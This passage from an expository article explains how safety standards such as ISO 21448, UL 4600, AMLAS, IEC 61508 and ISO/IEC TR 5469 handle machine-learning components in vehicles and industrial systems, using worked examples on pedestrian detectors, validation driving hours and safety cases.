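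The definition of intended behaviour supports this separation. Intended behaviour is what the developer considers normal, given the inherent limits of the technology. On this reading, if the developer knows that a detector misses some pedestrians, those misses are part of the intended behaviour rather than departures from it.

ISO's 2019 document was less consistent. One annex separated the recognition errors of neural networks from the systematic software failures that Part 6 covers, while another warned that training could introduce systematic faults. Both can be true. A colleague can find and correct a mislabelled batch of images, but a detector trained on carefully labelled images will still miss some people. An engineer looking at a single missed pedestrian may be unable to tell whether a labelling mistake caused it. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*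 (2021) leans towards the fault view, likening biased data sets and fragile models to ordinary software bugs because all of them result from an imperfect design process.

Much of the dispute is about whether a failure rate means anything for a trained model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind its failures. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that many trained models are statistical models, so their errors should count against the allowance a safety standard sets for dangerous random failures.

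*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) takes a position in between. It accepts that trained components fail systematically but still argues for a probability target for them, because some faults will almost certainly remain and engineers have good ways to estimate how often the car will activate them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) takes this approach to the detector in an emergency braking system, assigning it a constant probability of missing an object in any one image even though the detector is deterministic and has no memory of earlier images.

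This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the randomness is in the road. A fixed exam paper has a pass rate because the candidates vary, and a fixed model has a failure rate because the images vary. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the condition for acceptable safety as

Σ P(i) over inputs meeting A and G / Σ P(i) over inputs meeting A ≥ AC

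Here P(i) is the probability of meeting input i on the road, and A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions. G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy, such as detecting a pedestrian at a stated distance. AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds. P is the weak point because, according to Burton, nobody can ever fully know it for a system as complex as an automated car.

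A low average risk can also hide a specific danger, which strengthens the argument for treating such outputs as faults. Under the 2019 specification, developers may accept the system's response to a triggering condition only if the probability of a hazardous event is below the target and no particular scenario is systematically unacceptable. The example is a structure that makes the emergency brake act too hard every time. Even if such structures are rare, one would repeatedly endanger the people who drive past it every day.

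### How the answer changes the work

If a missed pedestrian is a software failure, the developer must apply the techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262 with the rigor required for its ASIL. For a functional insufficiency, the developer must instead search for the scenarios that trigger it, decide how much risk is acceptable, and show by testing that the car stays below that limit. The 2019 specification does not assign ASILs to SOTIF hazards, but developers may use severity, exposure and controllability ratings to adjust how much they test.

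ISO 26262 still applies when developers classify a model's wrong outputs as insufficiencies. Burton considers ordinary software methods suitable for the programs that train and run a model, but poorly suited to finding the limits of the model itself. Salay and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose connections change at random while the car is driving. This is a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, so the usual methods apply.

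ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 can both apply to a single function. For example, a team might limit how hard an emergency brake can act so that a false alarm does less damage. The limit is part of the intended behaviour when the team studies false alarms under ISO 21448, but ISO 26262 applies if the limit stops working.

### Annex D.2 and the training process

The 2022 edition covers trained models in Annex D.2. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the
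 section's title as "Implications for Machine Learning". Annex D is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. ISO's free preview omits its text, but the withdrawn 2019 specification covered the subject in Annex G, on "off-line training", meaning training that finishes before the model goes into the car.

Annex G treats the training process as a possible source of danger, so developers may need to build the data collection and learning system to safety standards and reduce bias or distortion in the data. They can treat some training steps as software tools and justify them under the ISO 26262 rules for tools, though ISO warns that this may not be enough.

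The process ISO 21448 describes resembles the one Borg and colleagues followed for their pedestrian detector, including a final test on data not used in training. Before that test, developers check the labels and check that the model's false alarms and misses on the training data stay within set limits. The separate test is needed because the model may have learned a coincidence in the training data. ISO 21448 also recommends a structured analysis of how each step could go wrong, including whether the routes, vehicles and drivers were varied enough.

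Most machine learning teams would recognise this as ordinary good practice. The guidance doesn't specify how much data is enough or how many errors are acceptable, so in the 2019 text, showing that a system is safe enough depends mostly on the validation target.

### Thirty million hours

ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, from the validation target, a test result that would show that the car meets the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's worked example for unintended emergency braking, which uses human driving as its baseline. Analysts divide the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The system should brake without reason no more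 than once in that distance, with an added safety margin.

The comparison overstates the harm from false braking, since most false braking does not end in a collision. It also overstates the system's benefit by assuming that the system prevents every rear-end collision that humans cause, when real systems prevent only some.

The next step is to turn a tolerable rate, λ, into an amount of driving. If hazardous events follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate, the probability of seeing none in t hours is

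P(no events) = e^(−λt)

Suppose that the developers want 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. They need a test so long that a car with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without an event. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives

t = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one event in ten million hours, t is about 30 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years, and at an average of 50 km/h they would cover 1.5 billion kilometres. Driving for ten million hours, the average interval between events, would give only 63% confidence.

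All of this assumes that no event occurs. If the plan allowed for one event from the start, about 47 million hours would be needed for the same confidence. If an event occurs and the team changes the system, the team has to restart the count. ISO warns that after an early failure, the extra driving needed may exceed the original amount.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, that events are independent, and that the test driving resembles customers' driving. It also assumes that someone notices every event, which is easy when a car brakes for no reason but much harder when it fails to detect a pedestrian outside its path.

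The assumption that failures are independent is especially hard to justify for trained models. Burton notes that their failures are not equally likely across inputs, so a detector that performs poorly at dusk may fail several times in one evening and then not for a month. Failures can also be linked from one image to the next. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten, and the car fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake once in 100,000 encounters. But if the pedestrian's dark coat causes the miss, the next four images show the same coat, and the rate could be close to one in ten.

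### What retraining does to the evidence

The 30 million hours are evidence about one set of parameters. Once the developers retrain the model, the car contains a different function, and the formula's result no longer applies. In 2019, ISO expected the distance between unwanted events to rise as engineers remove bugs and drop when they add features. Trained models may not follow this simpler pattern. Salay and colleagues warn that parts of an earlier safety assessment are hard to reuse because retraining can change the parameters greatly even when the behaviour stays similar.

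The specification does call for developers to retest known triggering conditions at every release and to document complete testing for any production release, but it allows them to test less if they can justify it. Retesting known scenarios is quick, but it doesn't cover the unlisted scenarios that the long drive was meant to cover, where a retrained model could have become worse without anyone noticing.

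Recorded data partly solves this problem, and ISO recommends being able to run new code on data from earlier configurations. A team that has stored its sensor recordings can play them to the new model in a fraction of the original time. This works fairly well for a detector, because the pedestrian is in the recording whether or not the model detects her. It works less well for the whole car, because braking earlier than the recorded car did would have changed what other drivers did next.

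### Criticisms and replies

The most practical complaint is that nobody can drive that far. ISO conceded in 2019 that the distance could be impractical and allowed developers to replace part of it with simulation and experience from similar systems. Developers can also count only the situations in which an error would matter, for instance when another car is following closely enough to hit a vehicle that brakes without reason. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed such methods for reducing the distance and found that all of them had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace tests on real roads.

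The industry seems ready to accept the gap. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving, suggested that cars that drive themselves under certain conditions need about as much real-world test driving as current driver assistance systems. The method in ISO 21448 would require far more, which would not be feasible. A developer who follows the draft's suggestion therefore has to rely on other evidence for most of the safety claim.

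Putze and colleagues object that the standard's basic terms are circular. It defines a hazard by reference to "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines. Its diagrams suggest a meaning based on functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but the definitions of those terms refer back to hazardous behaviour. They also note that controllability covers only the reactions of people, although in an automated car the system itself may have to prevent the harm. They propose starting from harm, then defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The problems they identify are serious for anyone calculating a risk, but editors could make the proposed changes without altering the standard's process.

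Czarnecki and Kuwajima find that ISO 21448 links an insufficiency to a wrong output and then to dangerous behaviour, but has no concept for a sequence of errors, such as a long run of misses that causes a crash when a single miss would not. This gap matters more for trained models. They propose specifying the dangerous pattern, for example as the total time the detector misses an obstacle during an approach. Engineers can work backwards from the crash to such a pattern and limit how often it may occur. This gives the detector's supplier a usable requirement and avoids treating each image as independent.

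Another difficulty is that ISO 21448 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so developers must judge it themselves. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that the standard keeps the definitions of risk and safety from ISO 26262, and that developers reduce the unknown hazardous scenarios until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The standard lists principles for deciding when that is, such as being at least as good overall as existing systems. Under that principle, as the 2019 specification explains it, a manufacturer may release a system that increases one risk if it reduces others enough to compensate. A car could then be somewhat more dangerous to pedestrians if it was much safer for its occupants. Developers have to record their reasoning, so an auditor can at least challenge it.

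### The second edition

ISO decided on 14 October 2025 to revise the standard, according to its catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German project page, gives the same date for the start of the work and assigns it to ISO's working group on functional safety. By June 2026 the project had only been registered in the committee's work programme, according to ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*. The scope on that page still matches the 2022 edition's word for word. That edition remains in use, and ISO has not announced any changes to how the standard treats machine learning.

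## UL 4600: machine learning inside a safety case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, is the clearest example of the system-level classification. It requires the developer to write a safety case for the vehicle and everything its safety depends on. That includes the trained model, because no driver is there to brake if the detector misses a pedestrian.

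### Origins and editions

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the safety company Edge Case Research, was a principal contributor to UL 4600. UL had a draft by March 2019 and was forming a panel to revise it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues (2019) described the draft later that year. The panel included developers, suppliers, academics, insurers, assessors and government representatives (Koopman, 2020). The version the panel voted on, UL (2019), is free to read and almost identical to the first edition, which UL published on 1 April 2020.

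In comments to NIST, the US standards institute, UL said the new approach responds to the challenge that machine learning creates for safety certification. UL's usual standards prescribe what a product must be like, and UL did not think this was practical for products that learn from data.

The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, sensors and object tracking. The third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added trucks in March 2023, although Koopman had announced a separate standard for them in slides from 2020. In 2021 Koopman expected an update every year or two, but the American National Standards Institute still lists the third edition as the most recent.

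### A required argument with no pass mark

UL 4600 standardises the explanation of why a product is safe. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Engineers call such a standard goal-based because it states what the developer must show and lets the developer choose how to show it. UL 4600 doesn't require the V-model or any other particular development process. It also sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, so it has no equivalent of an ASIL table or the validation targets that ISO 21448 calls for.

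UL 4600 contains a very long list of matters to address. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain the standard's structure in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Chapters 5 to 17 set out the content of the safety case in numbered clauses, and each clause has more detailed "prompt elements" under it. UL grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall.

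The developer has to consider every prompt on the list and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the vehicle does not have to cope with every difficulty listed. Developers often exclude a difficulty from the operational design domain, the conditions under which the vehicle is designed to work, but they must justify the exclusion. In an example from UL (2023), a company excludes snow but must still explain what happens when unforecast snow falls during a trip. It argues that the car can stop in its lane, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough in the town where it operates for the added risk of such stops to be acceptable.

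UL 4600 gives "item" a third meaning, wider than the one in ISO 26262. The item includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety, such as a route planner running in the cloud. The standard does not cover human supervision. If a car is designed to give a driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, UL 4600 covers whether it gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough. It is therefore of little use for driver assistance systems that rely mainly on an attentive driver for safety.

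Other standards can supply parts of the case. A company might develop its brake controller under ISO 26262, search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448, and cite both sets of results. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* calls UL 4600 an umbrella for such standards but says it requires no particular one. One branch of the argument can therefore treat a trained model as software, while the case as a whole treats the model's safety as a property of the vehicle.

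### What the case must cover about machine learning

The voting version of UL 4600 has sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), these sections specify claims without prescribing particular tests, and manufacturers have some freedom in how they support the claims. To claim that perception performs acceptably, a manufacturer must report at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives ("ghost" objects that aren't there).

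UL lists the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data within the standard's scope, and names training data, test data and reports from the field. Flawed training data can produce a bad model, and flawed test data can make a bad model look good, so a developer has to address both in the safety case, along with inaccurate simulations.

The data must also suit the place where the vehicle will drive. UL's examples of situations within scope include a field with cows and hay bales that serves as an overflow car park, and a crowd in the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground and the traffic lights out. A developer whose training images contain nothing like these scenes must either show that the vehicle handles them anyway or argue that it will avoid them. A related item, operation with incomplete or misleading sensor data, addresses robustness. The developer must also consider new types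 of object that appear on the roads after training.

Retraining falls under the rules on software updates. Ratiu and colleagues report that developers must mitigate the risks of each update and, when analyzing its effects, consider whether the measurements they take in service also need to change. Developers must also link those measurements to the version of the component that produced them. This link matters most after retraining, because it keeps the old model's results separate from the new one's. A company may argue that the old results still count, but it must document why.

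### A fragment of a case

Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles in a city centre, by day and by night. Here "missing" a pedestrian means detecting the person too late to stop, or not at all. One small branch of the safety case might read as follows, with invented figures:

- Claim 1: The shuttle detects pedestrians early enough to stop for them.
- Claim 1.1: The detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. The evidence is a test on 20,000 recorded encounters, with 8 misses.
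- Claim 1.2: The recordings are representative of the city centre. The evidence is a comparison of the recordings with street surveys, by time of day, weather and type of pedestrian.

The argument links the two lower claims to the upper one: a detector that does well on representative recordings will do well on the street. Eight misses in 20,000 is a rate of 0.04%. The upper 95% confidence limit, which allows for luck, is about 0.07%, still below the permitted 0.1%.

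Then a reviewer sorts the misses by type of pedestrian and finds that six of the eight occurred in the 40 encounters with people in wheelchairs. The detector misses 15% of wheelchair users and about 0.01% of everyone else.

Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The argument fails at the step from the average in claim 1.1 to claim 1, which a reader would take to cover every pedestrian. The evidence was correct. Claim 1.1 holds as an average, and claim 1.2 may hold too, since wheelchair users could well make up one encounter in 500 in that city.

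The company cannot exclude wheelchair users from the operational design domain, because it has no way to keep them off the streets. It could collect more images of them, retrain the detector and set a separate limit for each group. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for wheelchair users, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and the company has 40. Until it has more, it could run the shuttles more slowly. That shortens the stopping distance, which helps if the detector finds wheelchair users late but not if it misses them entirely.

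### Testing the argument in service

In the example, a reviewer found the flaw before anyone was hurt. UL 4600 assumes some flaws will get past reviewers, so it requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to act.

The shuttle company might track how often the shuttle first detects a pedestrian who is already inside its stopping distance, and attach a threshold of one in 1,000 to claim 1.1. This is a leading indicator, since it can reveal a problem before a crash. The number of collisions is a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

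When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers at two Volkswagen companies, list responses ranging from lowering the speed or keeping vehicles off some streets to grounding the whole fleet. The company might also change the training data or rewrite the part of the safety case that turned out to be wrong.

An indicator that crosses its threshold refutes the claim, but staying within the threshold doesn't prove it. If the shuttle's detector never registers a person, for example, the shuttle has nothing to count and the figure stays low. The company would need a second source, such as another sensor or people who review recordings, to catch such misses.

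Ratiu and colleagues describe how a whole set of indicators can fail. A safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator. A leading indicator may give too little warning to act on, and nobody can guarantee beforehand how well it will predict. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One of these "meta-SPIs" records a loss that occurred while every indicator lower in the case looked fine, which is useful to know but comes too late to prevent that loss. Another checks for the same mismatch between higher and lower claims within the case. This mismatch could show up in near misses, so the second meta-SPI has a better chance of helping before a loss occurs.

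### AMLAS, a case for one component

UL 4600 provides criteria for judging a safety case and leaves the writing to the developer. AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a method for writing a safety case for the ML component only. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verifying the model, and deploying it in the system. Each stage comes with a pattern, which is an outline of claims that the team fills in with its own evidence.

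AMLAS would have helped the shuttle company with claims 1.1 and 1.2. Its second stage turns "stop for pedestrians" into limits that the detector must meet, which is when someone should ask whether one limit is enough for all pedestrians. The third stage requires the team to justify what the data must contain, then show that the data contains it. UL 4600 gives less guidance on building this evidence, but its scope is much wider. AMLAS starts from a safety requirement that someone else has already set for the system. If that requirement allows one miss in 1,000, and this is too many for a busy city centre, a team can follow every stage of AMLAS correctly and argue soundly that the detector meets the requirement, but the shuttle will still be unsafe.

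An AMLAS argument fits well as one branch of a UL 4600 case. This takes considerable work, as the long list of evidence for Borg and colleagues' pedestrian detector suggests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Britain's defence research laboratory, provides another set of outlines, which cover the deployment and operation of autonomous systems with ML components. ISO/PAS 8800 later included an assurance argument in its approach to AI in road vehicles.

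### Can a developer write an empty case?

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that UL 4600 gives whoever writes the safety case a lot of latitude. A vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so the company that wants to sell the vehicle also decides what "safe" means. Acceptability concerns the item's total risk, and a highly recommended prompt is to add up all the risks. This total could hide the shuttle's problem, because wheelchair users are so few that the risk to them barely changes it.

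The rules on assessment only partly address this worry. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but according to Koopman's answers, the assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The deeper technical review is a self-assessment that draws on expertise within the development team. No one outside the company has to see the case. An assessment report states how far the company has conformed to the standard but leaves out the argument itself.

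Supporters reply that the prompts make it hard to leave out an awkward subject. A company that has never thought about snow or biased training data will find it on the list and must write something that an assessor can check. Koopman's *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022) presents the standard as a way to check both the completeness and the correctness of a case. The indicators add a test that good writing alone can't pass, because a claim about missed pedestrians has to hold up when the vehicle encounters real ones.

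The reply is convincing about completeness but weaker on correctness, because an auditor who checks that claim 1.1 has evidence will find 20,000 encounters and accept the claim. Noticing the problem with wheelchair users takes somebody who knows the subject and has reason to look, and the people who know it best are on the team that built the detector. The indicators would eventually reveal the problem, provided the company chose suitable ones and set honest thresholds. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

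In the slides *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) says the leading ethical issue in deployment is who decides what is safe enough, and on what data. He also asks whether conformance to safety standards should remain optional.

### Use by companies and regulators

Companies need not publish anything, so outsiders have trouble telling who follows UL 4600 and how strictly. Uber had a seat on the panel that approved it, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as "a suggested standard" and notes that it prescribes no overall design process, but neither statement commits Waymo to conforming. Volkswagen engineers' work on indicators suggests the company is seriously interested, though it is research and not a record of a finished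 assessment.

American regulators have taken more interest in safety cases than in UL 4600 itself. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Applicants would have needed independent assessments of their safety cases and of their conformance to industry standards. If "independent" had meant an outside firm, this would have gone further than UL 4600's rules. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2026, citing the comments received and progress on its other work. The federal government is now developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

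California rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require a manufacturer seeking a permit to give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a comprehensive description of its safety case. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department won't prescribe a safety standard because no single overarching one exists for automated driving. Manufacturers must state which standards and methods they applied. After comments from stakeholders, the department removed the words "compliance with" from its definition of a safety case. It kept the requirement that the description cover AI safety, on the grounds that machine learning carries risks of its own.

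The department will read a description of how the evidence supports the case rather than all of the evidence, which it considers too technical and voluminous to collect. An official reading about the shuttle would probably learn that the detector had passed a test on 20,000 encounters, but might never see the forty encounters that mattered. The department does not rely on the description alone. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also send operating data every month or quarter, and the department can demand details of specific incidents on public roads.

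## IEC 61508, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the railway standard: from a discouraged technique to technology classes

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in any industry, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for cars. Under IEC 61508, developers start with a piece of equipment, such as a robot or a chemical reactor, and add safety functions, such as an emergency stop, that bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The SIL serves the same purpose as the ASIL in cars.

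Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Like Part 6 of ISO 26262, it contains tables of techniques with a recommendation for each integrity level. One of those tables has long had a row for artificial intelligence.

### A row about repairing faults

The row's full name is "artificial intelligence fault correction", and it is in the table on software architecture. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and marks the technique "not recommended" at higher levels. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" but has to justify the choice to the assessor.

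Part 7 of the standard describes each technique. Its AI entry in IEC (2000) covers systems that forecast faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision while the equipment is running. The rules these systems use "might be derived directly from the specifications". The entry cites a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people.

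IEC doesn't explain the mark, but the entry refers readers to a warning about error-correcting codes. According to the warning, a safety system should normally discard faulty data, because such codes can repair only some errors correctly. The same concern applies to a program that attempts an uncertain repair when it could stop the machine.

The row was therefore not written for something like a trained person detector, which corrects no faults and follows no written rules. Analog Devices reads it as guidance on "the use of AI" in general, and suggests that in theory it extends to cars, since the writer could find no mention of AI in ISO 26262. That reading is understandable, because no other row has AI in its name, but the row discourages rule-based AI. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that standard methods can mostly verify AI of that kind. The methods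 in IEC 61508 cannot handle a trained model whose internal workings nobody can analyse.

A developer who read the row literally could put a trained detector in a SIL 3 safety function without using a discouraged technique. The rest of Part 3 would still apply, including its requirements for specifications and readable code, and the detector would face the same difficulties as under Part 6 of ISO 26262.

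Part 7 offers one way to justify trust in software that doesn't depend on reading the code. A team may rely on a module's operating history if it has at least a year of service under a known pattern of demands, an unchanged specification and no safety-related failures. IEC calculates that 300 runs are enough to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 100 demands. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000 runs. The same arithmetic produces the 30 million hours of test driving under ISO 21448, and retraining a model undermines the result in both cases. IEC expected operating history to suffice by itself only in rare cases, and Ladkin says the statistical evaluation of safety software is still controversial.

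### Classes and usage levels

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a more considered treatment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (*Artificial intelligence*), which came from their joint subcommittee on AI. Egawa and Mariani report in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022) that the subcommittee worked in liaison with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. A technical report sets no requirements, but Ladkin warns that courts may treat one as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

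India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the classification scheme. The scheme sorts an AI technology by class and by usage level. The class depends on what developers can show:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
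- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

The usage level depends on what the technology does. The examples in the right-hand column below are for a factory robot that must stop when somebody comes too close.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A person detector that stops the robot |
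| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions | A model that warns technicians of a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that proposes stopping distances |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot | A tool that helps to design the fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A detector that slows the robot early, so that the safety system has to stop it less often |
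| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A parts counter on an isolated computer |

At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards. Class II technology needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers assemble from existing standards and the advice in the rest of TR 5469. For Class III, no adequate set was known in January 2024. At level D the class makes no difference, because existing standards are needed only to ensure that the AI stays separate. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning during use.

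A single component can contain technology of more than one class. A neural network runs on libraries of ordinary C++ code, which belong in Class I because reviewers can check them under IEC 61508. The deep learning model itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

### Three components in the grid

Suppose a chemical plant has a small neural network that takes a reactor's temperature and pressure, estimates the margin between the reactor's current state and a dangerous one, and shuts the reactor down if that margin is too small. The chemists have a formula for the margin, but it is too slow to use in real time, so they trained the network to approximate it.

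The network's decisions are automatic, so its usage level is A1. Each of the two sensors can report 4,096 values, which makes about 16.8 million possible pairs of readings. An ordinary computer can run the network on every pair and compare each answer with the formula. There is a good case for Class I, and the introduction to TR 5469 supports it by describing a model as compatible with functional safety requirements where a known scientific relationship makes the model transparent and sufficiently complete. A strict assessor might prefer Class II because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. In either case, the exhaustive test would be the plant's main evidence.

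The camera-based person detector that stops the robot is also at level A1, but there is no formula for it to approximate and there are far too many possible images to test them all. It belongs in Class II if its developers can find adequate methods and in Class III if they cannot.

To help developers find those methods, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it (which includes training) and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they need, break them down into specific questions, pick methods that answer the questions, and set criteria for accepting the answers. Egawa and Mariani give the example of verifiability, which leads developers to ask how they can tell when they have finished verifying a network.

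They also list several scales for measuring performance, from single pixels to whole data sets. For the robot, the sequence of images matters most. If a detector processes 20 images a second and misses a person in the first ten, it detects them half a second late. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 0.8 metres closer in that time.

The detector's developers can also change the system around it, and Egawa and Mariani describe three patterns for doing so:

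- **Back-up:** a simpler function without AI takes over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. For a robot, it could just cut the power.
- **Supervision:** a conventional function restricts the AI to actions known to be safe, for example by capping the robot's speed whenever the gate is open.
- **Redundancy:** several models vote. This is for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits exist.

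The supervision pattern is older than the report. IEC's 2000 text describes a "safety bag", an independent computer that makes sure the main computer acts safely, though not necessarily correctly. It cites a 1980s conference paper on using AI to improve software safety.

Redundancy works better for the robot than it would for a car in traffic, because stopping is nearly always safe. The same IEC text allows a simple shutdown system to act if either of two programs calls for it. Two person detectors wired this way would miss somebody only if both failed at once, but they would also cause more needless stops. Egawa and Mariani recommend using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to make simultaneous failures less likely. Even so, two very different detectors could both miss a worker crouching behind a pallet.

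The developers could instead install a light curtain, a conventional device that stops the robot when somebody breaks a beam. If the detector then only slows the robot and warns people who come near, it moves to level C, but it still affects safety. Suppose the curtain fails once in 10,000 demands. If people break the beam ten times a year while the detector is working, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 1,000 years. If the detector stops working and people break the beam 200 times a year, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 50 years. Engineers who assess the curtain assuming ten demands a year are therefore implicitly relying on the detector.

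The grid is surprisingly strict about level C, which covers AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. It offers no way to use Class III technology at that level. A factory that followed the grid literally would leave out a helpful warning system because nobody could prove how well it worked, even if the light curtain alone was sufficient.

The third component is an offline design aid that never runs in the factory, such as a language model that proposes the robot's stopping distances. Its usage level is B1, because the function it helps to develop acts automatically. Nobody can verify everything such a tool might propose, which points towards Class III. But an engineer can check the distances it did propose by calculating how far the robot travels before it stops. If this check would catch any dangerous mistake, it could reasonably serve as the additional method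 that Class II requires. A tool that generated thousands of lines of control code would be much harder to place in Class II this way, since checking the code might take as long as writing it.

### Evidence instead of technique

The row in IEC 61508 names a technique and marks it for each SIL. A table of such rows would give all neural networks the same marks, regardless of their size and purpose. Under TR 5469, the reactor's network and the person detector can be in different classes although both are neural networks.

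A small change to a component can also change its class. If the reactor network had six sensors instead of two, there would be about 5 × 10²¹ combinations of readings, and checking them at a billion per second would take roughly 150,000 years. The plant would need a mathematical proof of the network's accuracy or another new kind of evidence, and the network might drop to Class II. TR 5469 states that no adequate methods were known for Class III when it was written, so research that produced a better verification method could move a component out of Class III without any change to the grid.

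The disadvantage of the classes is that they leave most of the judgement to the developer and the assessor, whereas a row in a table is crude but two assessors will read it the same way. Class II is close to circular because a component belongs there if suitable additional requirements exist, and the grid then calls for those requirements. The grid also has no axis for the SIL, so a person detector at SIL 1 and the same detector at SIL 3 fall into the same cell unless someone decides that the available methods are good enough for one but not the other.

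TR 5469 draws on all three classifications. It treats Class I as software and Class II as a separate technology, and its architectural patterns add system-level arguments. This is reasonable for a document that has to cover every industry, but it gives developers less guidance than a standard that uses only one classification.

### An objection from adaptive control

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 misdescribes some AI systems. TR 5469 typically treats AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries the model. The algorithm resembles a software library and has no safety role of its own, so the principles of IEC 61508 can often apply to it.

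Ladkin gives adaptive flight control as a counterexample. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that was meant to let the pilot keep control if the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Ladkin compares the network's role with that of the "algorithm" in TR 5469 and finds that almost nothing fits. The network sends commands to the actuators instead of making predictions, and wrong commands could crash the aircraft.

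The argument depends on that matching. Ladkin acknowledges that TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. It seems more natural to treat the network's parameters as the model and the code that runs the network as the algorithm. A frozen controller then fits the description well enough, because the code is ordinary software and the danger comes from the parameters.

Ladkin's conclusion holds up better for a controller that keeps learning in flight. The grid allows learning in use only at level D, where the AI cannot affect a safety function, and a flight controller can. TR 5469 therefore gives developers of such controllers little help, however they draw the diagram.

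### From a report to requirements

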